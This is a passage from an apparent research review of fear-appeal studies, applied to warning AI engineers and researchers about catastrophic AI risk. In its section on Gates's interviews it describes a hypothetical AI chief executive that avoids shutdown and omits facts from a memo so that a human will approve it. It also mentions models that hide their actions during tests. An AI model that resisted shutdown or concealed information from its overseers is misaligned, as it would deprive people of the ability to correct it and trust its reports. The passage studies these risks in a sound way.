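Both teams found that confidence in the remedy mattered more than belief in the threat. *Testing the Dominant Mediator in EPPM* (Xie, Siponen and colleagues, 2024) compared efficacy with fear among people who already used anti-malware software at home. Perceived threat was more strongly linked to the intention to keep using the software through efficacy than through fear. But all these results rest largely on correlations, and people may come to trust a security program because they use it.

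The result for response costs may not apply to engineers with careers at stake, because the actions studied, such as installing a program or changing a password, take little effort. The rewards of not acting, such as the saved time that Wall and Buche mention, are more relevant. In the analysis by Lowry and colleagues, such rewards were associated with both defensiveness and inaction. If the same is true in AI laboratories, a bonus for releasing a model on time could make engineers more inclined to dismiss warnings about it, and better evidence about the danger would not remove that incentive.

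### When the employer bears the loss

One would expect employees to take less care with security at work than at home, because the theft of customer records from a work laptop mostly harms the company and its customers, while the theft of family photographs harms the employee. In support of this, Mou and colleagues found that the relationships in protection motivation theory were generally weaker at work than in private life. But the link between intention and behaviour was strongest at work and where people had to comply with rules. Employers can require a task and provide the tools for it, which makes intentions easier to carry out.

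Another research team ran the same experiment separately on personal users and people in organisations. To the team's surprise, the people in organisations reported more fear and more motivation to protect themselves. Concrete warnings also worked better than abstract ones and changed actual compliance as well as intentions. Employees may care a great deal about a threat to their organisation if the warning makes clear how it affects them.

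Employers can also make a threat personal by punishing people who ignore it. Johnston (2015), in *Leveraging Threats through Sanctioning Rhetoric*, gave city workers messages about risks to the city's data, such as losing a USB stick full of unencrypted files. Some of the wording told workers that by ignoring the advice they were "letting down your peers and administrators" and might face swift and serious punishment. Wall and Buche list this among the studies in which fear appeals raised the intention to behave securely.

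The threat of punishment also gives workers a reason to follow security advice even when it might not protect the data. Encrypting a file might not stop a determined thief, but it will keep the worker out of trouble. An AI engineer who faces punishment for skipping a test likewise has a reason to run it, but not necessarily to look hard for faults. Wall and Buche also cite research in which employees who considered punishment or monitoring unfair reacted in ways that damaged security. An engineer who fears punishment might hide a fault rather than report it.

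### From users to developers

None of these experiments tested a fear appeal on software developers. This is a serious gap because a developer's mistake can expose everyone who uses the program, while an office worker's mistake mostly endangers one employer's data. The discussion below applies the findings about users to developers, who may react differently.

Suppose a developer writes a login page that inserts whatever visitors type directly into a database command. An attacker could type in a command and read every customer's record. The developer's code editor could only mark the line as dangerous, or it could also offer a safe replacement that treats the visitor's text as plain data. With the replacement, she doesn't have to search for a fix or wonder whether she can carry it out.

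The evidence on users favours including the fix in the warning. *Scaring People is Not Enough* (Dupuis, Jennings and Renaud) compared several kinds of message about passwords in a large randomised experiment, including one that relied on fear alone, and concluded that fear alone was not enough. The cookie warnings also appeared right beside the button that solved the problem. But developers may stop noticing warnings if the editing tool marks fifty other lines in the same red.

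A workshop could show a developer how an attacker would use a security flaw to read her own customers' records, the kind of concrete warning that worked better on users. Wall and Buche also report that frequent security training is associated with greater response efficacy. But they warn against making people overconfident, because someone who trusts her own ability to stay safe may not use the protective tool. A skilled developer might read her code herself and skip the automatic check, and an AI engineer might assume she would notice if a model were deceiving her.

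Colleagues may matter as much as the warning. In both spyware studies, people were more inclined to use the software if they thought people around them supported it, with coefficients of 0.298 and 0.31. This is also a correlation, but it replicated much better than the link between severity and efficacy. If a team expects every login page to pass a security test, a new developer may run the test without being frightened into it.

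A developer also needs time to act on a warning. Renaud and Dupuis describe a series of conditions that someone must meet before acting, including wanting the result, believing that the action will achieve it and knowing how to carry it out. The last condition in the series is opportunity, which few models of fear appeals include. A developer may meet all the other conditions but have a release due tomorrow. Another warning won't help her, but her manager could help by postponing the release.

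### Applying this to AI engineers

Like security staff and developers, many AI engineers have a defined role and can perform concrete tasks, such as testing a model before release or limiting what it can access. They also share responsibility with colleagues. One poorly guarded route is enough for a dangerous model to get out of a laboratory, just as one unencrypted USB stick is enough for a thief to steal data. For tasks like these, the security research suggests that a laboratory should tell engineers what the fault is, give them a test for it and set aside time to run it.

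But security failures are common and often visible. A company that loses customer records usually finds out eventually, and its staff can learn which precautions would have helped. Renaud and Dupuis consider such feedback essential, because people who can tell that a precaution works have a reason to keep taking it. AI engineers get similar feedback on small failures, such as a coding agent that deletes the wrong files. But they can't tell from a year without a catastrophe whether their tests prevented one.

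Many security flaws also have known fixes. Once the developer replaces the unsafe line on her login page, she can repeat the attack and see that it fails. An engineer learns less from repeating a test on a model that hides its actions, since it may hide them during the test too.

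## Experiments on climate and AI warnings given to the public

Climate messages are a closer comparison for warnings about catastrophic AI risk than warnings about tetanus or spyware are. Engineers working on AI risk, like people trying to stop climate change, can't solve the problem alone and can't see which disasters they helped to prevent. Researchers have tested climate messages on tens of thousands of people. A few have also tested AI warnings on the public, though mostly by asking people what they thought or intended.

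### A gloomy message in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One, a deliberately gloomy text with pictures, warned readers who worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". It focused on the consequences of climate change, so in Witte's terms it was mostly threat. A comparison group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

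Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes. Those who used social media also said whether they would share a tip about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, everyone could plant up to eight real trees by doing a tedious task. Each page contained 60 numbers, and participants had to find those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree per completed page.

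| Outcome | Effect of the gloomy text |
|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Little or none (the best message added 2.3 points out of 100) |
| Support for climate policies | Little or none on average (the best message added 2.6 points), but a fall among people with low to moderate belief |
| Willingness to share the tip | 12.1% more than the comparison group, the largest increase for any message |
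| Trees planted | Fewer than the comparison group |

The text made people more willing to share information but less willing to plant trees. Effort may partly explain this, because participants only had to say they would share the tip, while planting eight trees meant checking 480 numbers at the end of a survey.

Effort alone would explain why the text failed to increase tree planting, but not why it reduced it. Vlasceanu and colleagues found that the messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete. Someone who has set aside fifteen minutes for a survey has less time left to plant trees after a long message. Tree planting also fell after two messages that were not gloomy, one asking people to write a letter for a child to read in the future and the other inviting them to work with fellow citizens. This suggests that time mattered more than despair. But some of the negative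 effects remained after the researchers adjusted for the time each person had spent, so time may not be the whole explanation.

Vlasceanu and colleagues also suggest that vivid consequences may have made planting a few trees seem futile. That would fit Witte's model, in which a growing threat can overwhelm moderate confidence in a remedy. But the instructions described tree planting as one of the best ways to combat climate change, so any sense of futility would have had to outweigh that reassurance. A third possibility is that people who had already backed a policy or agreed to share the tip felt they had done their part. The researchers doubt this, because people who did more of one thing also did more of the others. But committed people may do more of everything even if each good deed makes them slightly less inclined to do the next, so this pattern doesn't rule out the explanation.

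Much AI safety work resembles the number task. For example, an engineer might have to check 60 records of a coding agent's actions for signs of concealment. After a gloomy talk about extinction, she might forward an article to her colleagues and leave the records unread. A shorter talk would help if this one took up her afternoon, but if it convinced her that reading the records is pointless, she needs a reason to think they matter.

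The gloomy text reduced support for climate policies among people whose initial belief was below about 65 out of 100. But it also made people who generally did not believe in climate change more willing to share the tip, which suggests that doubters did not simply reject the message. A sceptical engineer could likewise respond badly to a warning on one measure and well on another, so asking only one question afterwards would be a poor way to judge the warning's effect.

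In a linked experiment, behavioural scientists and members of the public tried to predict the effects of these messages on Americans. The scientists predicted the effects on beliefs and policy support better than the public did, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting. People who write warnings for engineers should therefore be cautious about relying on intuition to judge what will make engineers act.

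### Fatalism and collective efficacy

*I have no future*, a commentary on climate communication, uses "climate doomism" to mean the belief that catastrophe is inevitable and it is too late to act. It argues that doomism leads to despair, which undermines action. Witte's model makes a similar prediction about fatalism, but the commentary is not an experiment. The gloomy text does not settle whether doomism undermines action either, because a person can learn that climate change is terrible without concluding that it is too late.

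There is better evidence that belief in collective efficacy helps. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 31,324 Americans to one of 17 messages or to a five-minute video about tying knots. The video took about as long as the messages, so the time problem in the 63-country experiment is less of a worry here.

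The most consistently effective message described successful campaigns and promised that taking part would make people happier and more connected to others. One example was the Sunrise Movement, a climate activist group that the message credited with advancing climate policies through an American law. Participants also wrote about their own experiences of acting with others. The message increased a combined score for actions that raise public awareness, such as joining a mailing list or committing to attend a march, by 10 points out of 100 (*d* = 0.30), and a similar score for political action by 6 points (*d* = 0.16). The larger effect is about the same as the average effect of fear appeals in the meta-analyses, although this message did not rely on fear.

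Another message, which combined frightening consequences with injustice and possible solutions, did less well than the message about successful campaigns. By Witte's reasoning it should have done well, since it contained both threat and efficacy. Most participants presumably already knew that climate change was dangerous, so more threat may have added little. The messages also differed in their examples and writing exercises, so the comparison can't show that replacing fear with hope made the difference. In follow-up work, Goldwert and colleagues found that efficacy beliefs explained most of the successful message's effect, but that efficacy and positive emotion worked best together.

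A message about guilt, which emphasised how much carbon dioxide Americans emit and their shared responsibility for it, had no detectable effect on any kind of advocacy. Warnings to AI engineers often contain a similar accusation, and this result gives little reason to think it helps. However, one American is responsible for a tiny part of the country's emissions, while an engineer may have written the code that trains an AI model. She might therefore feel guiltier, and respond with either more effort or more denial.

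The message about successful campaigns had less of a lead over the others when the action took effort or money. Goldwert and colleagues also offered to deliver a letter to each participant's political representative, and 41% of the comparison group wrote one. A message presenting environmental protection as patriotic increased letter-writing the most, with an effect equivalent to a rise from 41% to about 47%. A message about keeping America's landscapes pure increased real donations the most (*d* = 0.18). Both results come from exploratory analyses, so they are less certain than the main ones.

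Other evidence on donations is less encouraging. ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most cited climate messages* summarises an experiment on 13,000 Americans in which climate messages, notably one about the purity of American land, changed beliefs but not donations. Goldwert and colleagues contacted their participants again after two weeks and found no differences between the groups. But only about a quarter replied, too few to detect effects of this size, so it is unclear whether the effects had disappeared.

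Telling people how much they contribute to a problem may not help much either. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Mann and Falk, 2025) tested 17 approaches on 7,624 participants. Messages about social relevance increased sharing of news articles the most. Feedback about people's carbon footprints, which environmental agencies often recommend, failed to change their behaviour. Telling an engineer how much her work adds to AI risk might similarly inform her without prompting her to do more, especially if she sees no way to reduce the risk with her colleagues.

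### Fearful and hopeful articles about AI

For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to join a comparison group. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

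The fearful article raised people's estimates of extinction risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of people who read the fearful article rated the risk a 7, compared with 2% of the comparison group. They were also a third as likely as the comparison group to rate it a 1. However, readers found the fearful article less credible, which limited its effect.

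All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small and could be due to chance. Frightened readers were more supportive, as were readers who thought regulation would work. This is consistent with Witte and Allen's finding that threat and efficacy have separate effects.

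The fearful article, however, most increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and readers who felt hopeful were less supportive. People who expect safety measures to succeed have less reason to stop. Similarly, a hopeful account of alignment research might lead one engineer in a laboratory to join that research and reassure another that she can carry on training larger models. Hope may therefore encourage some protective actions and discourage others.

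Readers of the fearful and hopeful articles were also slightly more likely than the comparison group to say they would look for more information or talk to others about AI risk in the next six months. Roniger did not check whether they did. She warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article of each kind, so some of the results could be due to differences in content or style rather than emotion.

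Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the worry that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, while others read about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025), the catastrophic headlines increased fear of catastrophe without making people less alert to present problems, which still worried them more. An engineer who takes extinction seriously therefore need not care less about a model that discriminates against job applicants, though she may not have time to work on both.

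The Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares adds weaker evidence. At the event, Soares gave a 13-minute talk and then had a 35-minute conversation with Kestin, who raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose between broad ranges, so the median could only move in large steps. The average rose by about 6 percentage points, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer as before. The share who strongly agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

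The survey had no comparison group, so these changes can't be attributed to the arguments alone. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the matched results. Soares gave the talk and also co-wrote the survey report.

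A pilot study by Noah Wilson has similar problems. He gave 100 Americans one of four short texts about AI risk, and 79% said afterwards that they were more concerned. But he had no comparison group, and he asked people directly whether the text had changed their minds, so they could easily give the answer he seemed to want. Twenty of the participants were his friends and relatives. The differences in results between the four texts could easily have been due to chance, so the study can't show which argument works best.

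### Does talk of extinction put people off?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk to the public about jobs and children instead of extinction. They think that people become defensive when reminded of death, and that most people underestimate exponential growth, which makes forecasts of rapid AI progress seem unrealistic. They add that people engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own lives, which is hard with an AI takeover because nobody has experienced one.

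A survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025 tested which topics would mobilise people. It used 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs and children scored highest, and messages about extinction scored lowest.

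This method ranks messages but can't show whether any of them puts people off. If a message about jobs would persuade eight people in a hundred to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade five, people who judged the messages accurately would rank extinction lower, even though it would still gain signatures. People may also misjudge what would make them act. Trippenbach and colleagues had no comparison group and recorded no actions, and they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that their psychological explanations apply to AI.

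Roniger's experiment is evidence against the stronger claim that people dismiss the danger when they hear about extinction. Far fewer readers of the fearful article called the risk extremely low, whereas more should have done so if the article had made many of them defensive. The catastrophic headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also increased concern. Neither result rules out a defensive minority, and readers found Roniger's fearful article less credible, which suggests that some did resist it.

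The weaker claim, that concrete harms mobilise people better, has more support. Hoes and Gilardi's participants worried more about present harms. Goldwert and colleagues found that a message about what climate change costs households did the most to increase commitments to fly less and eat less beef, and also increased advocacy. But part of its effect may have come from its emphasis on acting together. Making a danger concrete also does not always lead people to act. In the 63-country experiment, a message about recent disasters near people's homes raised belief in climate change more than any other message, but it reduced tree planting, as the gloomy text did.

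Even the message about jobs may not easily lead to political action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but seldom thought of a political response. They often saw retraining as their own responsibility, though it would protect only themselves.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that measures prompted by familiar harms will also reduce catastrophic risk. Public anger about chatbots and teenage suicide, for example, could lead to compulsory testing before release and independent audits, which regulators could later use to look for more dangerous behaviour. They admit that governments might instead stop at age limits for chatbots. Similarly, an engineer within a company who builds a good system for testing how a chatbot treats distressed teenagers may make it easier to test for concealment, but only if somebody extends the system.

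They also acknowledge that people in AI safety, themselves included, were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". They consider such people unusual, which may be right because anyone the warnings repelled would not have joined the field. Some engineers may be unusual in the same way, so a message that ranks last with the public could still be the one that persuades them.

### From citizens to engineers

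Citizens in these experiments mostly gave opinions about what governments and companies should do. Engineers would have to change their own work, which would demand more of them, and this difference grows with each outcome.

| Outcome | Effect of frightening messages on the public | Closest equivalent for an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Higher concern about AI | Believing that her own model could be dangerous |
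| Support for regulation | More support, about as much as after a hopeful article | Accepting an inspection that delays her release |
| Support for a pause | More support, and most after a fearful article | Stopping a project she has worked on for a year |
| Costly action | Fewer trees planted after the gloomy climate text; Roniger did not measure it for AI | Giving up evenings to test a model, or risking her job by complaining |

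A teacher who supports a six-month pause gives up very little, because the pause stops somebody else's project. An engineer could lose a bonus, miss a deadline or see a competitor release first. She might also support a pause that applied to every company but continue her own work until one began. This need not be hypocritical, but it means that a high score on a survey question about pausing would be weak evidence of what she will do this month.

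Even among citizens, results can differ between easy and effortful actions. In the comparison group of Goldwert and colleagues' experiment, 68% were likely to commit to supporting politicians who favour climate action, but only 19% reported signing a petition on the spot. The difference in difficulty between endorsing regulation and refusing to release a model is much larger. The 63-country experiment also shows that a message can even push easy and effortful actions in opposite directions.

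Engineers also know more about AI than most of the public, so they may learn nothing new from a warning that impresses newcomers. But other differences may make engineers more likely to act. A worried citizen can write to a politician, but an engineer may be able to act directly by running a test or asking for a release to be delayed. She may also need only a dozen colleagues to change her team's plans, while a climate campaign needs millions of supporters. A frightening message that leaves the public feeling helpless might therefore move her to act if she believes the test would work and her colleagues would join her.

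## What AI researchers did when given the arguments

Few people in the experiments described so far knew much about AI. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, presented the arguments for catastrophic AI risk to 97 AI researchers in interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. About five months later, Gates asked most of them whether the conversation had changed their beliefs or their work. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates selected 92 of the 97 at random from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, in 2021. The other five came from outside recommendations.

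These researchers are more like engineers at AI laboratories than patients or students are, but most had less at stake than those engineers. About two-thirds worked only in universities and about a fifth only in industry. The largest group was PhD students (38), and only three were software engineers. A doctoral student who works on image recognition can accept that AI may become dangerous without concluding that her own model is dangerous.

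The interviews took place about nine months before the release of ChatGPT, and Gates used GPT-3 as an example of how far AI had come.

### Two arguments and the replies

Gates first asked whether AI would ever be able to do all current human jobs, including scientist and chief executive. Three-quarters said at some point that it would. Of those 73 people, only 32% thought it could happen within 50 years, while 40% thought it would take between 50 and 200 years (some gave more than one answer). The AI Futures Project's November 2026 update forecasts that AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, so a warning given today is about a much closer danger.

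Gates then asked people to imagine an AI chief executive whose owner tells it to maximise profit, try not to exploit people and avoid running out of money. Researchers find it hard to turn wishes like these into something a computer can optimise, so the system may pursue a slightly different goal. Gates asked people what they thought of the argument that very capable systems will be dangerous because their goals will differ slightly from the ones their designers intended.

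The other argument concerned instrumental incentives, which are reasons to want something because it helps with another goal. The AI chief executive notices that it can't maximise profit if people shut it down, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even though it has no instinct for survival. It also needs a human to approve a one-page memo before it can act, so it leaves out facts that might lead the human to refuse.

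For each argument, 55 people called it valid at some point in the conversation, and many also called it invalid. Fifty-eight people called the alignment argument invalid, but only 40 never called it valid, so at least 18 gave both verdicts. Some were presumably thinking aloud about an argument new to them, since only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

Those who objected to the alignment argument often said that researchers would solve such problems in their normal work, or that companies would test their systems and add safeguards before release. Others thought that designers would choose a better objective, that humans have alignment problems too, or that alignment need not be perfect. The most common objections to the other argument were that nobody would design a system with the incentives it described, and that humans or other AI systems would monitor it. Seventeen people considered deliberate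 misuse of AI a bigger problem, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

### What had changed by the summer

In late July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, leaving out the 11 who had agreed before their interviews to share their transcripts. Of the 82 who answered, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it caused them to take new action at work. Because the sample is small, the true share who would report new action after such an interview could plausibly be from about 9% to 24%.

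Gates had no comparison group, and researchers had many other reasons to think about AI in 2022. The person asking the question had also spent up to an hour talking with them, so some may have said yes out of politeness. Gates did not establish what the 12 had done. However, some who said no added comments about things like projects and decisions, which suggests they took the question to mean something substantial.

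About 60% of the researchers who had rejected the alignment argument reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, compared with 45% of those who had called it valid, so such an effect did not necessarily mean agreement. New action was more common among those who had found the argument valid (9 of 47, compared with 3 of the other 35), but a difference that size could be due to chance. Overall, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% reported new action. This gap resembles the one in the health experiments, where messages changed intentions more easily than behaviour.

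In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) looked for what predicted which researchers would report a lasting effect or new action. Neither their opinions of the arguments nor their forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive predicted this. The best predictor was whether they said during the interview that they had changed their minds about something. Of the 58 people with an answer to that question, 24 said they had, and they were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, so the share among all 97 researchers was probably lower.

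None of the interviewees who said they had not changed their minds reported taking new action later. Almost all of the 12 who did report new action had never heard of AI alignment before the interview. Similarly, in Kestin and Soares's Harvard survey, newcomers raised their estimates of the risk after the talk, while self-described experts did not. The experts' initial estimates were no higher than the newcomers', so the difference was not simply due to experts having less room to raise them. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 points on a 5-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience.

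### Agreeing with the argument and wanting to work on it

Gates also asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment, and 55 gave some kind of answer. Three already did, and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or need incentives or a more specific research question. Many of the others felt the problem was not theirs to address because of their priorities, skills or positions. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems, and some thought they were too far from the forefront of research to be a good fit.

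One would expect people who accepted the argument to be keener to work on the problem. Fifty people answered both questions, and the published percentages correspond to these numbers:

| Verdict on the alignment argument | Already working on it | Potentially interested | Not interested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 3 | 9 | 25 | 37 |
| Not valid | 0 | 4 | 9 | 13 |

Among those who accepted the argument, 12 of 37 (32%) were interested in alignment work or already involved in it, compared with 4 of 13 (31%) among those who did not. But Gates usually avoided asking sceptics about alignment work, so as not to frustrate them, and the 13 who answered may have been unusually open to it. If everyone without an answer is counted as uninterested, the shares fall to 12 of 55 (22%) and 4 of 40 (10%). Interest may therefore have been about equally common in both groups, or about twice as common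 among those who accepted the argument.

The way Gates's team classified the answers adds more uncertainty. One person assigned most of the labels, such as "valid" or "interested", and could see everything else the researcher had said. Knowing that a researcher had rejected the argument, that person might have read a vague remark about future work as a no. Gates sometimes corrected the labels but did not check them all.

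Gates concluded that the question about alignment work did not really measure agreement. Researchers seemed to interpret it more practically, as asking whether they were free to take on a project that counted as alignment and was close to their existing research. In fear-appeal terms, that question concerns self-efficacy and response costs. A speech recognition specialist may think alignment is important but have no idea what she could contribute without starting her career again.

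Even interest did not lead to action in this group. Eleven of the 13 potentially interested researchers answered the follow-up, and none reported doing anything new at work, compared with 7 of the 28 who had said no to alignment work. If the interested researchers had been just as likely to act as those 28, the chance of none doing so would have been

$$0.75^{11} \approx 0.04$$

That is low, but Gates and a colleague examined dozens of relationships in the same data, and a few results like this should appear by chance. Mentioning the subject to a colleague, which might count as a new action, would also be easier than starting an alignment project within five months.

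### Four short readings

Gates gave everyone roughly the same arguments. To learn whether some arguments work better than others, a researcher has to assign them at random, as Field did in the 2025 survey described earlier. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most were academics, and about 16%, or at most 18 people, worked in industry.

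The AI researchers rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading one of four texts. The first was a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The second was Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which warns about several technologies. The third was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth was a WIRED article about preventing the malicious use of AI, which mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction.

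Readers found Russell's text the most plausible and convincing. After the readings, they agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about them, but neither change was statistically significant. Field suggests that they may have been defensive or found it hard to update their beliefs. Some disliked what they read, and one complained, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

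But the survey was too small to distinguish resistance from a modest effect. Only 87 people reached the final part, or about 22 for each reading. For two groups of *n* people, the smallest difference that a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting is approximately

$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With 22 people in each group, *d* is about 0.85 after a small correction, nearly three times the average effect of fear appeals (*d* = 0.29). If one of Field's readings had worked as well as the average fear appeal, the test would have had only a 16% chance of detecting the effect.

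Detecting an effect of 0.29 takes

$$n = 2\left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{0.29}\right)^2 \approx 190$$

people in each group, or about 760 for four readings. About 8% of the people Field emailed reached the end, so a survey of that size would need some 9,500 emails.

Field also knew what people had believed beforehand, which makes a better test possible. If people's answers before and after were strongly correlated (0.8), a comparison that adjusted for the earlier answers could detect an effect of about 0.5 with the same 87 people, which is still too large. Field could also test whether all 87 people changed on average, but a quarter of them had read the WIRED article, and people sometimes change an answer just because they are asked twice.

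### Does familiarity bring concern?

Field's other main finding was that people who knew little about AI safety before they read anything were more likely to see AI as a controllable tool. Opinions fell into two clusters. People who held this view tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always switch them off. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

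Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people familiar with the term, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals will seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Among those who knew this term well, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others.

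The paper's figures for how many people knew about instrumental convergence are inconsistent. According to the abstract, 21% had heard of it. Elsewhere, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, so the abstract must understate how many had heard of it.

Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The correlations support this only weakly. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The sample also included a small group of safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship in AI safety. They knew the terms, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 out of 5, compared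 with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. A small group like this can produce a correlation even if learning the terms would change nobody else's mind. The correlation could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

Many researchers nevertheless know little about the subject. In *My hobby*, a blogger describes asking 38 people at the NeurIPS conference what "AGI", a term central to many warnings, stands for. Only 63% knew that it stands for artificial general intelligence, which means AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. One person suggested "Amazon general intelligence". A warning full of such terms may confuse some engineers rather than frighten them or make them defensive.

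### Which texts researchers like

Late in 2022, Gates and Collin Burns compared eight introductions to AI safety in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*. They paid about 28 randomly selected authors of conference papers to read or watch them. The participants rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was, all on scales from 1 to 7. Combining the three ratings gave this order:

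1. Jacob Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI*
2. Gates's own talk about the interviews
3. Sam Bowman on why language researchers should engage with AI safety
4. John Schulman on frequent arguments about alignment
5. Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine*
6. Paul Christiano's talk on current alignment work
7. Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard
8. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI

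The researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field. In their comments, they asked for empirical evidence and complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. Russell's text was the favourite of the four readings in Field's survey but came only fifth here, so its success there may have depended as much on the three readings it was compared with as on Russell's argument.

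Gates and Burns ranked the items by how much researchers liked them but did not ask whether anyone had changed their mind, so the ranking doesn't show which items were most persuasive. Commenters on the study pointed out that Steinhardt barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about existential risk, while the two least popular items may have been the most direct about it. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt's posts and carry on with her career unaffected, but would come away from Gates's talk knowing the basic arguments for catastrophe. Another wondered whether readers were judging the authors' reputations, and suggested repeating the test with the names swapped. Participants also knew that Gates had given one of the talks, though Gates thought this made little difference because people criticised the items freely.

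Marius Hobbhahn describes similar preferences in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022). As a doctoral student in Germany, he had between 100 and 200 conversations about AI safety, mostly with other doctoral students. People were less likely to take him seriously when he started with extinction than when he started with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of understanding what happens inside a model, which also interested them more. These are one person's impressions, and his explanations improved with practice, but those impressions match the comments that Gates and Burns collected.

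Hobbhahn found that even people who agreed that the problem was serious and knew how they could contribute seldom changed what they did. Young academics need publications, and they worried that journals and colleagues would not take safety research seriously. Some preferred to redescribe their existing research to sound like safety work, as Hobbhahn admits he did himself. An engineer could do the same by calling an ordinary software test a safety evaluation. Researchers who count protective actions by asking people what they do would then overestimate the effect of a warning.

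### Offering people a next step

Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit that offered machine-learning professionals one-to-one calls about AI safety. It held calls with 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025. Calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and nearly everyone had only one. They were structured like a fear appeal with an unusually detailed efficacy section. The caller introduced the catastrophic risks, then discussed research related to the person's expertise, as well as specific jobs, courses or sources of funding.

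Of the people who gave feedback straight afterwards, 78% said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. But only 52% gave any feedback, so the 78% amounts to about 41% of everyone who had a call. An earlier update from Arkose shows how large they thought the change would be:

| Expected effect of the call | Share of 86 people |
|---|---|
| Faster by up to 3 months | 61.6% |
| Faster by 3 to 12 months | 13.9% |
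| A significant change of direction | 3.5% |
| None of these | 21% |

These are predictions that people made just after a friendly conversation. Arkose also sent a form six months later and reported in a funding appeal that people had taken "a variety of concrete actions". The text of the appeal included no numbers, and Arkose kept individual successes private to protect the people involved. There was also no comparison group, and some of these people would have moved towards safety work anyway, which is especially likely for those who came through organisations such as 80,000 Hours.

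Arkose found 62% of the people it spoke to by emailing conference paper authors, and judged that 46% of this group had no prior knowledge of AI safety. Only 2.3% of people replied to such emails. A laboratory that offered its engineers similar calls during working hours would probably reach many who would have ignored a stranger's email, and these engineers might be harder to persuade.

Asked how it appealed to researchers who already had stable jobs, Arkose said its staff mostly stressed that people could do good in the field and that safety research was respectable, could appear at leading conferences and could attract funding. With professors, they often discussed open grants. These points addressed the worries Hobbhahn had heard. Arkose ran out of money and closed.

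### Fear, unfamiliarity or honest disagreement

Most of what researchers told Gates can be read as beliefs about threat and efficacy, but each reply can also be explained without assuming the researcher was afraid.

| Reply | In terms of threat and efficacy | Explanation without fear |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI is centuries away or will never come | Low susceptibility | In 2022, AI systems still failed at many simple tasks |
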